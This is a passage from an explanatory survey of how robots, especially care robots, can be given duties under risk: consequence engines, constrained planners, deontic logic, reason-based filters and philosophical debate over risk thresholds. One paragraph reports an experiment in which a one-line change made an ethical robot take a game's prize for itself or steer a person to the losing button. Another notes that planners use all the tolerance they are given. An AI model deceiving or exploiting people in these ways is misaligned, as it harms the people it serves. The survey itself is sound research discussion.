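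Bremner and colleagues demonstrated the system in five set-ups, again with two NAOs, and describe one representative trial of each. In one trial, the "human" ordered the robot to go to a dangerous object and then walked towards it. The robot intercepted the "human" and then went to the object as ordered. Its predictions of travel times were somewhat inaccurate, so it approached the "human" from the side instead of waiting on the path, but it replanned about once a second and still intercepted the "human" in time.

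### Guessing what a person is about to do

In these experiments, the robot assumed that the "human" would walk in a straight line, but real people are less predictable. Vanderelst and Winfield think a robot's model of a person need only be as complex as the robot's job requires. They mention RIBA, a nursing robot that estimates a person's comfort while lifting them out of bed.

*Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots* (Zapata, Pérez and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot, Shadow, that lists the objects in a person's field of view and treats each one as a possible destination. It simulates the person walking there, with their gaze at various heights, to see whether they might trip over something they haven't noticed. If a simulated walk ends in a collision, Shadow simulates its own possible moves until it finds one that prevents the collision. Usually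 it drives up to the obstacle, so that the person notices the robot and walks around both.

Zapata and colleagues ran 180 simulated trials and discarded 13 in which the robot detected no intention. In the remaining 167, it missed no real danger but raised false alarms in about 20 per cent. Roughly four in ten of its warnings were false. It found a response in about three-quarters of a second on average. Six people also steered a simulated walker with a joystick. Once the robot came into view, all six avoided an object they could not see. Five people crossed a real room while reading a paper, with a backpack in their way. Shadow moved in time to warn all five, who were surprised to varying degrees.

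A false alarm does little harm when the robot responds only by driving across a room. If it responded by seizing someone's arm, the same error rate would mean many needless grips and some bruises. Shadow also leaves the person free to walk wherever he likes. Zapata and colleagues leave open what Shadow should do when several people are in danger, a problem the e-puck failed to solve in 2014.

The evidence for these systems is encouraging but limited. Most of it comes from tests of robots avoiding other robots, and no test involved a robot holding a person. In a talk, Winfield (2025) said that very few explicit ethical agents had been demonstrated, partly because they are very hard to build.

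### Why rank outcomes this way?

The best argument for this approach is that it puts the person's safety ahead of the robot's other tasks, in a way anyone can check. Under the 2014 rule, no amount of progress on those tasks can make up for leaving someone in more danger. The rule needs no special provision for harm through inaction, because the engine scores standing still like any other action. It also doesn't require anyone to collect ethicists' verdicts on sample cases first.

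An investigator looking into a fall could use Bremner and colleagues' recorder to see which options the robot considered, how it scored them and which comparison determined its choice. She could then tell whether the robot's prediction or its priorities were wrong. This would be much harder if the robot combined its scores into a single weighted total.

People need to be able to inspect the robot's priorities because the same predictions can serve other goals. In Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, a robot helped a "human" choose the winning button in a game. Changing one line of code made the robot take the prize for itself, and another change to that line made it point the "human" to the losing button.

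### Is it still a duty?

The consequence engine evaluates actions only by their results, but a duty does not depend on results alone. Vanderelst and Winfield openly describe their aim as consequentialist. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who reached the same conclusion after reading the 2014 paper. She thought the robot could take one kind of moral consideration into account, which is a weaker claim than that it can choose the right action all things considered. Winfield adds that it is much harder to see how to build a robot with duty-based ethics.

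Still, the ranking resembles a duty in that it forbids the robot from trading the person's safety against its own goals. It is even stricter than most duties. Under the 2014 rule, a robot that could always make someone slightly safer by hovering nearby could never do anything else. Bremner and colleagues' thresholds avoid this by letting the robot treat a person as safe enough.

The resemblance ends when every option carries some harm to people. The robot bumps into the woman because 4 is less than 10, and the score would be the same if something else bumped into her. A designer could bring the engine closer to Ross's view, which puts not injuring people above helping them, by scoring "injured by the robot" as worse than the same injury from a fall. But the designer would still have to decide how to rank an action that only might injure someone, and the rule gives no guidance on that.

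### The man in the chair

None of these engines assigns a probability to an outcome. The first three predict one future for each action. Zapata and colleagues' robot simulates several futures, but it responds if any of them ends in a collision. The 2014 scores also mix probability with severity, since a score of 10 means "likely to fall into a hole" and a score of 4 means a collision that is unsafe but probably low-risk.

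A designer who applies the 2014 rule to the chair case has to choose what the engine compares. Suppose a serious fall or a serious injury from the grip scores 10, and a bruise scores 4, the same score as a low-speed collision.

| What the engine compares | Stand back | Hold | Safer for the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| Worst possible outcome | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Probability of serious harm | 0.04 | 0.007 | Hold |
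| Probability of any harm | 0.04 | 0.107 | Stand back |
| Average danger score | 0.40 | 0.47 | Stand back |

In the first two rows the rule treats the man as equally safe either way, ignoring a nearly sixfold difference in his risk of serious harm. The robot therefore does whatever is safest for itself, which is probably standing back, since a falling man could pull it over. Bremner and colleagues' system would not necessarily handle a tie better. In a supplement to their paper, they assume that no two options ever get exactly the same score. If no option comes out best, their program selects nothing.

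Comparing the probability of serious harm seems the most sensible of the five methods, and under it the robot would hold him. The last row gives the opposite result only because a bruise scores 4. If a bruise scored 1, the averages would be 0.40 and 0.17, and the robot would hold him under that method too.

An engine could estimate these probabilities by running each simulation many times with small variations. The 2014 set-up could simulate about 300 seconds of activity between decisions, enough for 15 ten-second runs of each of two actions. But even with a perfect simulator, 15 runs would miss a 4 per cent risk about 54 per cent of the time. Faster computers would allow more runs, but this would help only if the simulator modelled well how frail people fall.

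Thresholds reintroduce a difficulty of the integer scale. If the designer counts a 5 per cent chance of serious harm as safe enough, both actions pass and the robot chooses between them on some lower-priority consideration. If the limit is 1 per cent, only holding him passes.

The 2014 rule does not take the man's refusal in version B into account. The later NAO systems could treat it as an order, but they rank orders below his safety. With the 5 per cent limit the robot would obey him, and with the 1 per cent limit it would hold him against his will. Whether a competent man gets his way would then depend on the number an engineer chose to define "safe enough". The design of Bremner and colleagues' robot also assumes that people do not know which objects are dangerous, whereas this man understands that he might fall.

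Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, acknowledge that simulation is no good at detecting risks to a person's free will and autonomy. They suggest that a robot may first have to find out what the person wants, and how strongly. In their example, a home-support robot whose owner smokes might check that she knows the dangers and, if she does, let her smoke. A care robot that worked the same way would ask a man who wants to get up whether he knows he could fall and, if he said yes, let him get up on his own.

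## Limiting the probability that a duty is broken

Winfield's engines put a person's safety first and let the robot's task decide only what is left over. Engineers who plan with Markov decision processes usually start from the task. They reward the robot for doing its job well, then rule out every policy that would break a duty too often. The planner has to:

maximise the expected total reward of policy π

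subject to P(π breaks duty *i*) ≤ εᵢ for every duty *i*

The number εᵢ is the risk limit for duty *i*.

Some planners limit an expected penalty instead. If each breach carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalty equals the expected number of breaches. The probability of at least one breach cannot be higher than that number, so a limit on the expected penalty also limits the probability.

### What the limit covers

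In the chair case, the same limit can permit or forbid an action depending on which injuries it counts.

| Limit for one rise | Hold | Stand back | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury caused by the robot, at most 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 | Both |
| Serious injury caused by the robot, at most 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 | Stand back |
| Serious injury from any cause, at most 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.04 | Hold |
| The same, and the man has refused (version B) | 0.007, but refused | 0.04 | Neither |

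In the first row, the task reward determines which of the two actions the robot takes. A robot rewarded for keeping the man on his feet will hold him, and one rewarded for finishing its medicine round will probably walk on. A limit on the injuries a robot causes does not by itself require it to help a man who is about to fall.

The designer also has to specify what period the limit covers. If a limit of 0.01 on the probability that the robot causes an injury applies to each rise separately, the robot can hold the man every time, since each hold has a 0.002 risk of injuring him. If the limit applies to a hundred rises together, and the risks are independent, five holds bring the probability almost to the limit (1 − 0.998⁵ ≈ 0.00996), and the robot would have to stand back for the other 95.

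### Penalties and a tolerance

In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein keep the reward for the task and add a "moral principle", a test that every policy either passes or fails. The planner looks for the best policy that passes. They argue against subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the robot breaks a duty, because a small change to the reward can change the robot's behaviour a lot, and because a single total hides an exchange rate between things that have no common unit.

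They offer three such tests, each a simplified version of an ethical theory. The test for divine command theory forbids any action that could lead to a forbidden state. The test for virtue ethics allows only what a moral exemplar has done in the same state. The test for Ross's prima facie duties has three parts:

- a set of duties;
- a penalty for neglecting each duty in each state; and
- a tolerance τ, which the expected total of all the penalties must not exceed.

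Since all the duties share one tolerance, the robot can accept a higher risk of breaking one duty if the risk of breaking another is lower. Suppose a bruise from the grip carries a penalty of 5, a serious injury from the robot carries 100, and the tolerance τ is 1. Holding the man has an expected penalty of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so it passes. A grip that never bruised anyone but had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious injury would also pass, with an expected penalty of 1. A designer who objects can give each duty its own tolerance, because the method allows several principles at once.

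The planner uses occupancy measures to find the best policy. The occupancy measure of an action in a state is the expected number of times the robot performs that action there, with later times counting for less. Total reward and total penalty are weighted sums of these measures. The planner can therefore use linear programming, a standard method for maximising one weighted sum while keeping others within limits.

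A single rise is small enough to solve by hand. Let *h* be the probability that the robot holds the man, and use the expected values from the original table as the reward. Give a serious injury caused by the robot a penalty of 1 and set the tolerance to 0.001. The problem is then:

maximise −1.2*h* − 4(1 − *h*)

subject to 0.002*h* ≤ 0.001

The reward increases with *h*, so the planner chooses the largest value the limit allows, which is 0.5. In effect, the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to hold the man. A designer who set the limit at 0.001 presumably meant to forbid a grip with a risk of 0.002, and it would be hard to explain the coin toss to a man who fell when the robot didn't hold him. To prevent this, the designer can apply the limit to each action or allow only policies that don't randomise.

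Discounting is a second problem. If each step counts for 99 per cent of the one before, an injury at the hundredth step counts for only 37 per cent of an injury now. A broken hip is just as bad if it happens later in the day, although discounting may be reasonable for rewards.

Svegliato and colleagues tested the planner on simulated cars that had duties to drive carefully and smoothly. They measured the "price of morality", the task value a car loses by complying with its duties. On one route it fell from 16 per cent at a tolerance of 3 to 8 per cent at a tolerance of 9. At the higher tolerance, the car also randomised, sometimes speeding on the first road when few pedestrians were about. A planner that gains from breaches will use all the tolerance it has, so a designer should set the limit assuming the robot will reach it.

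They also asked seven planning and robotics experts to make a car follow some moral requirements, once by editing the reward and once by setting duties and a tolerance. Setting duties and a tolerance took 24 minutes on average, and every resulting policy met the requirements and was otherwise optimal. Editing the reward took 45 minutes on average, and most of the policies were too slow or broke the rules too often. The sample is small, but the result supports the worry about adjusting rewards.

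### Duties as formulas about probability

A designer can also use deontic logic to state a duty that includes a probability. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital. Its reward favours the shortest route, but it ought to avoid a children's playground with a probability of at least 0.75. The obligation has to be probabilistic because the drone moves in the intended direction only 70 per cent of the time, so it may be unable to guarantee that it will stay out of the playground. The probability of avoiding the playground is not discounted over time, so a late breach counts as much as an early one.

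Their logic is called Expected Act Utilitarianism. It represents the future as a branching tree:

- A moment is a point in the tree where the robot chooses an action.
- A history is one complete path through the tree, and it has a value.
- An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the robot has taken it.
- The quality of an action is the expected value of what follows, assuming the robot chooses the best action at each later moment.

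In symbols, the quality of action K is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′) × max Q(K′)

where the sum runs over the moments m′ that K may lead to, and the maximum is over the actions K′ available there. An action is optimal if no other action has a higher quality. The robot "ought to see to it that" A is true if every optimal action guarantees A.

In the chair case, holding the man is the only optimal action, because −1.2 is greater than −4. Holding him guarantees that his probability of serious injury is at most 0.01, so the robot ought to ensure that the probability stays within that limit. The robot has no obligation to ensure that he avoids serious injury, because holding him doesn't guarantee that he will.

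The original logic considered only the robot's present action. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added strategic obligations, which depend on what the robot achieves if it follows an optimal policy throughout. Suppose the best plan is to fetch a lifting belt and then use it to help the man up. Fetching the belt doesn't guarantee that the robot will use it, since the robot might leave it on the floor. Under the strategic version, the robot ought to see to it that the man is lifted with the belt, because every optimal policy includes both steps.

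Calling these obligations duties is strange, because they come from maximising value. If a bruise were weighted 40 instead of 5, standing back would be optimal and the robot would no longer be obliged to keep the man's risk below 0.01.

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, partly avoid this by separating two rewards. One is for the robot's mission, such as getting through a care routine quickly, and the other is a hidden moral reward from which the obligations are supposed to follow. Nobody writes down the moral reward, and they concede that trying to may be circular, because one would need the obligations to decide which histories deserve a high value. In practice, the designer states the obligation, and the algorithm uses only the formula inside it. This suits someone who thinks duties don't depend on results, even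 though the logic's name suggests that they do.

Their algorithm improves a policy step by step, where λ is the lowest acceptable probability of satisfying the formula:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the formula.
2. Calculate the probability of satisfying it from each state under the current policy.
3. In each state, keep the actions for which this probability would be at least λ if the robot took the action once and then went back to the current policy.
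4. Switch to whichever of these actions has the highest long-run reward, if that is an improvement.
5. Repeat until no state changes.

Makarova and Abbas present a proof that the final policy satisfies the formula and that no single permitted change would improve it. The proof has a gap at step 3, because an action that is harmless when taken once may not be harmless when the policy repeats it. Suppose a robot must eventually deliver a man's medicine with probability at least 0.9, and its current policy is to take it to him straight from the kitchen. Tidying the hall first passes the test, since the robot would then return to the kitchen and deliver the medicine as before. But if tidying earns more reward, the new policy is to tidy the hall every time the robot is in the kitchen, so the robot never delivers the medicine.

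A limit on injuries could fail in the same way, because one extra hold adds only 0.002 to the day's risk, but a new policy adds that much at every rise. Recalculating the probability under the new policy before accepting the change would prevent this.

Makarova and Abbas tried the algorithm on two very small problems. In the first, with four states, it found the best permitted policy. In the second, with six, it stopped at a policy worth 26 when the best permitted one was worth 79. Letting the algorithm sometimes choose at random among the permitted actions helped it move past such policies to better ones. When the task was to reach a goal without entering a hazard, the algorithm at its best setting found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs. These results are weak evidence of how it would perform on a care robot, which would have vastly more states. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have a program that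 checks existing policies in models with tens of thousands of states, so checking may be the more useful tool for now.

### Filters built from ranked reasons

All these methods need someone to list the duties in advance. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that would learn its duties from criticism. In the paper's example, the robot carries a parcel across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the river, and people in the water, who will drown without help.

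The robot's reasons are default rules, which hold unless something stronger overrides them. One rule requires the robot to wait if someone is on the bridge, and another requires it to rescue someone who is drowning. If no available action satisfies both rules, the robot follows the one with higher priority. A filter then removes every action that conflicts with the obligations that still hold, and the robot uses the remaining actions to make its delivery.

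A "moral judge", which could be a person, watches what the robot does. If the robot waits while someone drowns, the judge tells it that it should have rescued them and why. The robot adds the rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rules it had just followed. This is easier for the judge than filling in the Andersons' numerical scores, because people already criticize each other this way.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a prototype, tested in simulation, that treats obligations to achieve something separately from obligations to avoid something. If the robot has to rescue someone, a policy trained for rescues takes over. If it only has to avoid knocking people off a bridge, it carries on with its task, but a filter applies the risk limit by allowing only actions that are "sufficiently unlikely" to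 break the constraint.

In the chair case, "the man is swaying" could be a reason to steady him, and "he has told the robot not to touch him" could be a reason to keep away. In version A, only the first reason applies, so the robot holds him if the filter's limit on injuries permits it. In version B, the two reasons conflict, and the robot stands back if it has learned to rank the refusal higher.

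This ranking handles the refusal well, but it doesn't account for how likely the man is to fall. The robot treats "swaying" as either true or false, so it gives the same answer whether his chance of a serious fall is 4 or 90 per cent. Dargasz leaves the use of expected outcomes in ranking reasons to future work. The robot also learns each priority by first getting a case wrong, so most of its training should take place in simulation.

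### Legal norms for a robot arm

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes the most physical of these systems. A simulated arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, and the central cell is forbidden. The rules can have exceptions. For example, the cube may enter the centre with a green sign, which the arm can obtain by first taking the cube to a checkpoint. A care home could similarly write a rule against holding residents, with an exception for those who have agreed to be held.

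Before each push, a learned model predicts where the cube will end up, and the planner compares three-push plans. The arm makes only the first push of the chosen plan, and then the planner runs again. Waldner and colleagues compared three versions of the planner. One ignored the law, one discarded any push predicted to break the law, and one subtracted a fixed penalty for each predicted violation. The table shows how often each version got the cube's centre to its goal, and how often it kept the whole cube out of the forbidden cell except when a rule permitted entry.

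| Version | Reached the goal | Obeyed the rule about the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Pays a price for violations | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discards illegal pushes | 66.2% | 65.5% |

This comparison bears on whether to treat a duty as a constraint or as a penalty. The version with a penalty broke the rule whenever the expected progress outweighed the penalty. A larger penalty would presumably have improved compliance, but someone would have had to guess the right size for every task. The version with a constraint followed the rule better, though the arm reached its goal much less often.

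Even the constrained version broke the rule in about a third of runs, mainly because its predictions were wrong. It discards a push if the model predicts a violation and keeps it otherwise, without estimating how likely the prediction is to be right. Adding a 4-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised overall compliance from 64.7 to 88.7 per cent. A version given the cube's exact position reached 93 per cent.

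The definition of a breach mattered about as much as the predictions. When Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs counting only the centre of the cube, compliance with the rule rose from 65.5 to 94.8 per cent.

The legal reasoning took about 17 milliseconds per decision, which is fast enough for a care robot, but the rest of the planning took 12.5 seconds per push, so the man would fall before it finished.

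### What a limit protects

When a robot maximises expected utility, a large enough benefit can justify any risk to the man. If his hospital valued a punctual medicine round highly enough, the robot would accept a 10 per cent chance of breaking his hip to stay on schedule. A limit of 0.01 on the probability of such an injury would forbid this, however much the hospital valued punctuality. The limit preserves this important feature of duties, which a weighted sum loses, and still allows the small risks a robot must take to help anyone out of a chair.

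People outside the engineering team can also check a limit. For example, a regulator can test whether a robot seriously injures more than one person in a hundred without knowing its reward function. If a care home recorded 300 holds with no serious injury, that would be fairly good evidence that the rate is no higher than 1 per cent, because a robot with a true rate of 1 per cent would produce such a record only about 5 per cent of the time. Equally strong evidence for a limit of 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 holds without a serious injury. Waldner and colleagues' system, like Bremner and colleagues' recorder, logs the rule behind each decision and the facts it relied on.

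Makarova and Abbas admit that a threshold can look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive one from component failure rates and a broader argument about what risk is acceptable. This is a good justification for a limit on the probability that a motor fails, but a weaker one for a limit on the probability that a robot acts against a person's refusal.

### When nothing is permitted

In the last row of the chair table, the robot will either stand back, which exceeds the limit, or hold the man, which overrides his refusal.

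Svegliato and colleagues call a system "unrealizable" if no policy satisfies its moral principle. The planner then returns no policy, and the designer has to reconsider the duties or the model before anyone uses the robot. It is much better to discover a conflict at this stage than when the robot is already helping someone. But if the limit applies to the average risk of a whole policy, a policy can meet it and still exceed it in some situations. If the man refuses 9 per cent of the times he stands up and the robot holds him the other times, his average risk is 0.09 × 0.04 + 0.91 × 0.007 ≈ 0.00997. The policy passes because this is below the limit of 0.01, although his risk is four times the limit each time he refuses.

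Makarova and Abbas' algorithm also needs a permitted policy to start from. If the robot later reaches a state from which it can no longer satisfy the formula, the algorithm permits every action, and the robot chooses by mission reward alone. For example, a robot whose only duty was to prevent the man from falling and breaking his hip would go back to its chores after he did. If the robot can still satisfy the formula but every action leaves the probability of doing so below λ, step 3 removes every action, and the algorithm has no rule for choosing one.

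When two reasons conflict, the reason-based robots follow the higher-ranked one, or choose at random if neither ranks higher. Dargasz defends the random choice as a way to avoid paralysis, like that of the donkey that starves between two equal piles of hay. A random choice is harmless when the options are equivalent, but in version B it would lead an untrained robot to seize a competent man against his will about half the time. Ranking also fails if a single constraint rules out every action, as a zero limit on injury from any cause would. Dargasz acknowledges that zero limits can have this effect.

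Waldner and colleagues wrote some of these situations into their rules. If one rule requires the cube to be in the centre and another forbids it, the arm stops moving. If the cube is already in the forbidden cell, the arm has a repair duty to move it to the nearest legal cell. A care robot needs repair duties too, such as calling a nurse after a fall. It also needs to detect correctly when they apply, because 53 per cent of the constrained arm's repair duties arose when the cube wasn't in the forbidden cell.

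Stopping is a safe default for a robot arm handling a cube, but a robot that stops beside a man who is half out of his chair leaves him with the 4 per cent risk of a serious fall. If the robot is already holding him when he objects, stopping could mean continuing to hold him after he has told it to let go.

Some of these conflicts arise because the model has too few options. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) gives the example of a power company whose model allows only high and low prices, so it overcharges customers when a normal price would be best. Suppose the robot in the chair case could also offer the man an arm. If that cut his risk of a serious fall to 0.009, the robot could respect his refusal and stay within the limit. If it cut the risk only to 0.02, the designer would still have to decide whether to override his refusal or allow a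 risk above the limit.

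## Minimising expected violations of duty, and the dispute over risk limits

In planners such as the one by Svegliato and colleagues, the designer chooses a risk limit. Philosophers disagree about whether any such limit is a sensible way to apply an absolute duty. Much of the debate responds to *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), and to their example of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche.

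Suppose a moral theory absolutely forbids killing an innocent person but permits killing a would-be murderer to save his victims. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people unless someone shoots him. The person with the rifle can't tell whether the skier is trying to kill the ten or hasn't noticed them. The theory gives an answer in either case if the facts are known, but it gives no guidance if there is, say, a 20 per cent chance that the skier is innocent.

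Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to fill the gap. The theory could forbid the shot if there is any chance that the skier is innocent, if that chance exceeds some threshold, or only if he is certainly innocent. Huemer argues that none of these works. As with a robot's grip, a rule that requires certainty forbids almost nothing, and a rule against any risk forbids far too much. In Huemer's example, any action might break a forgotten promise, so an absolute duty to keep promises would make every action wrong if no risk were allowed.

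One defence of zero tolerance limits the duty to things the agent can be sure about, such as its own intentions. A robot that steadies a man doesn't intend to bruise him, so a ban on intentional harm would still let it help. Huemer replies that uncertainty remains, because someone may fully intend to harm a person without knowing whether that person is innocent. Similarly, the robot is certain that it intends to hold the man but may be only 90 per cent sure that it heard him say no.

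### Why 5 per cent and not 6?

The remaining option is to set a threshold, and the obvious objection is that any particular number looks arbitrary. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney imagines someone who has a ticket to a big game but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house. It would be odd if going to the game were perfectly fine at a 27 per cent chance of breaking a promise but strictly forbidden at 28 per cent.

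Tarsney thinks one threshold does have a principled basis. An option "stochastically dominates" another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose that keeping a promise is better than any pleasure, that breaking one is worse than any loss, and that the game is otherwise more fun than painting. Painting then dominates if the chance that he promised to paint is 50 per cent or more. At 49 per cent it doesn't, because the game is slightly more likely than painting to be at least as good as an afternoon of innocent fun.

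A threshold of one half is far too lax for a care robot, because it would permit a grip with a 49 per cent chance of breaking a hip. Tarsney makes the same point about a judge who might punish an innocent person. He treats one half as a minimum requirement that other principles may tighten, so the designer would still have to justify a limit of 1 per cent.

If the limit rose with the benefit, the robot could take a bigger risk to prevent a worse fall. Kolker and colleagues warn that this could soon turn into an elaborate form of utilitarianism, which the limit was supposed to avoid.

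### Small risks add up

Jackson and Smith's argument against thresholds adds a second skier, who threatens another ten people. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. The theory permits shooting either of them. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, or 7.84 per cent, so the theory forbids shooting both. This violates the principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which holds that if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, it should be right to do both.

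A limit of 1 per cent on each hold has the same problem across a whole care home. If 50 residents each stand up ten times a day and the robot holds them every time, it performs 500 holds a day. If each hold carries a 0.2 per cent risk of serious injury, which is within the limit, the chance that the robot seriously injures at least one resident that day is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

A limit on probability also ignores severity. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* for giving AI systems absolute constraints, but objects to theories that round small probabilities down to zero. Such theories give no reason to prefer a small risk of killing one person to the same risk of killing a billion. Barrington counts the theory in Bjorndahl, London and Zollman's 2017 paper on Kantian decision-making among them. Rounding down appeals to followers of Kant, who hold that a person's worth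 cannot be traded against other goods. If they can disregard a tiny risk to someone, they never have to say how much convenience would justify it.

Lazar points out in *Duty and Doubt* that whether a probability counts as small also depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Suppose a robot may ignore any outcome with a probability below 1 per cent. It can't ignore a 10 per cent chance of a bruise. But if its designer lists bruises on eleven different parts of the arm as separate outcomes, each has a probability of about 0.9 per cent, and the robot can ignore them all.

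### Moving the limit

The natural reply to the problem of repetition is to apply the limit to the robot's whole policy. A limit of 1 per cent across 500 holds would allow each hold a risk of at most about 0.00002, a hundredth of the risk in the chair case. Huemer objects that a rule like this would forbid criminal courts. Even if juries convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, a country that held millions of trials would almost certainly punish an innocent person.

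Someone also has to decide whose actions count toward a risk limit. If a juror must count other juries' mistakes, the standard of proof rises with every trial in the country. If she counts only her own, two jurors at the same trial may need different standards because one of them has served before. Similarly, if each robot has its own allowance, a household can double the permitted risk by buying a second robot.

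A designer could let the limit grow with the number of holds, for example by allowing one serious injury per 500 holds. This is a sensible way to regulate a machine, but it limits the rate of injuries rather than the probability of breaking the duty, so whoever sets the limit accepts that the robot will sometimes break the duty.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend the threshold differently. They argue that it avoids Jackson and Smith's dilemma if the duty rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own risk of being shot while innocent, but neither can object to the combined risk of 7.84 per cent, because neither faces it. By the same reasoning, the robot could hold each of 100 residents five times, because each would face a risk just under 1 per cent and nobody would face the 63 per cent.

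Huemer tests this idea with a soldier who can end a just war in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. If the limit on risk is 10 per cent per person, he must not shoot the brother but may destroy a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has a 10 per cent chance of dying.

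Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes a man who wants to drive to the shop for running shoes, but driving will release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is about 1 in 7 billion, which is no more than the risk the man would impose on a passenger. Tenenbaum argues that he is still not permitted to drive, because he knows beforehand that someone will almost certainly die and have a complaint against him.

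These examples are hard to answer. A limit on the risk to each person can't be the only limit, but it is still worth having because it stops a care home from concentrating the risk on one frail man who gets up a hundred times.

Tarsney would judge each choice separately, and a series only by the choices in it. He argues that deontologists already refuse to tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, so they have no reason to judge a series as a whole. On his view, if it is permissible to shoot each skier, it is permissible to shoot both.

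If one bullet could kill both, Tarsney still counts two choices, provided that the marksman could also have shot them separately. If he can only shoot both or neither, it is a single choice and exceeds the limit. A robot with two independent arms might therefore be free to catch two falling residents, while a robot whose arms move together would have to let both fall, even though the risk is the same. Tarsney admits that such results count against his view.

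Tenenbaum accepts a conclusion the others try to avoid, that a series of actions can be wrong even if each would be fine on its own. Suppose a man takes his dog to work, where one colleague is allergic. The dog could harm her only if all three got stuck in the lift, which is so unlikely that he may take the dog in it. Then he gets a job as the lift operator and brings the dog every day. No trip is riskier than before, but he could no longer call an accident a tragic coincidence, because committing himself to all the trips is a different act from taking one.

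On this view, a company that installs a robot to hold every resident does something different from a robot that holds one man once, and the company must answer for all 500 holds together. That seems right, because the people who adopt the policy are the ones who can foresee how the risk accumulates. The view is less helpful to a programmer, because a program needs a definite point at which repeated holds become endangerment. On Tenenbaum's account, duties apply to kinds of act, such as killing, endangering and imposing a trivial risk, and the boundaries between these kinds may be vague.

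### Adding up the violations

Huemer's own suggestion is to give up absolute duties. If breaking a duty for certain counts against an action with weight W, then a probability *p* of breaking it counts with weight *p* × W. Adding these up gives the expected violation of an action:

expected violation = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ

where each *w* is the total weight of the duties that the robot breaks in one possible outcome.

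Minimising expected violations deals with both objections to limits. Worse violations have larger weights, so severity counts. If the weights simply add, so do the expected violations of repeated actions, and the verdict on a series can't contradict the verdicts on the actions in it. For example, when holding a man has a lower expected violation than standing back, 500 similar holds have a lower expected violation than standing back 500 times.

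Huemer would let a large enough benefit outweigh any violation. Barrington proposes a stricter rule, under which the agent first minimises expected violation and uses expected value only to break ties. No number of medicine rounds completed on time could then justify a worse expected violation. Barrington's main argument is that if an AI system concludes that it would be best to kill millions of people, it is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have discovered a good reason to do so. Similarly, if a care robot calculates that it should break a man's hip to keep to its schedule, the engineers should suspect the calculation.

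The chair case needs three weights: 100 for a serious injury caused by the robot, 5 for a bruise and 3 for touching the man after he has refused. Whether the robot also has a duty to prevent falls is a separate question, so the table covers both possibilities. If the robot has that duty, a serious fall also has a weight of 100.

| Duties and version | Stand back | Hold | Lower expected violation |
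|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to prevent falls, version A | 0 | 0.7 | Stand back |
| No duty to prevent falls, version B | 0 | 3.7 | Stand back |
| Duty to prevent falls, version A | 4 | 1.2 | Hold |
| Duty to prevent falls, version B | 4 | 4.2 | Stand back |

In version A, holding scores 0.7, as it did under Svegliato and colleagues' penalties. With a duty to prevent falls, the 0.005 chance that he falls anyway adds 0.5. In version B, the refusal adds 3 for certain, because the robot can't hold him without touching him.

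Without a duty to prevent falls, the rule becomes zero tolerance again, and the robot always stands back. It would do so even if the man had a 90 per cent chance of falling, because standing back scores 0 and every hold scores more.

With such a duty, the answer in version B depends on a margin of 0.2. The robot would hold him against his will if the refusal weighed less than 2.8 instead of 3, or if standing back left him with a 4.3 per cent chance of a serious fall instead of 4 per cent. Setting the weight at 3 means judging that touching him after a refusal is exactly as bad as a 3 per cent chance of seriously injuring him. Few people could say confidently whether the weight should be 3 or 2.7.

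Uncertainty about the refusal makes this worse. If the robot is 90 per cent sure that the man said no, the expected weight of touching him falls to 2.7, and the robot holds him. Tenenbaum would say that the robot should find out whether he refused. He gives the example of a host who doesn't know whether a guest is vegetarian. The host has a duty to ask her and can't just infer the answer from her having lived all her life in Texas. A robot should likewise ask the man again if it has time, although someone who is already falling may not be able to answer.

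### Rounding

Exact ties between expected violations are rare, so expected value would almost never matter under the rule as stated. For example, a robot would abandon its whole medicine round to reduce an expected violation from 1.2 to 1.199. Barrington therefore rounds each expected violation to the nearest multiple of some number *n* before comparing them.

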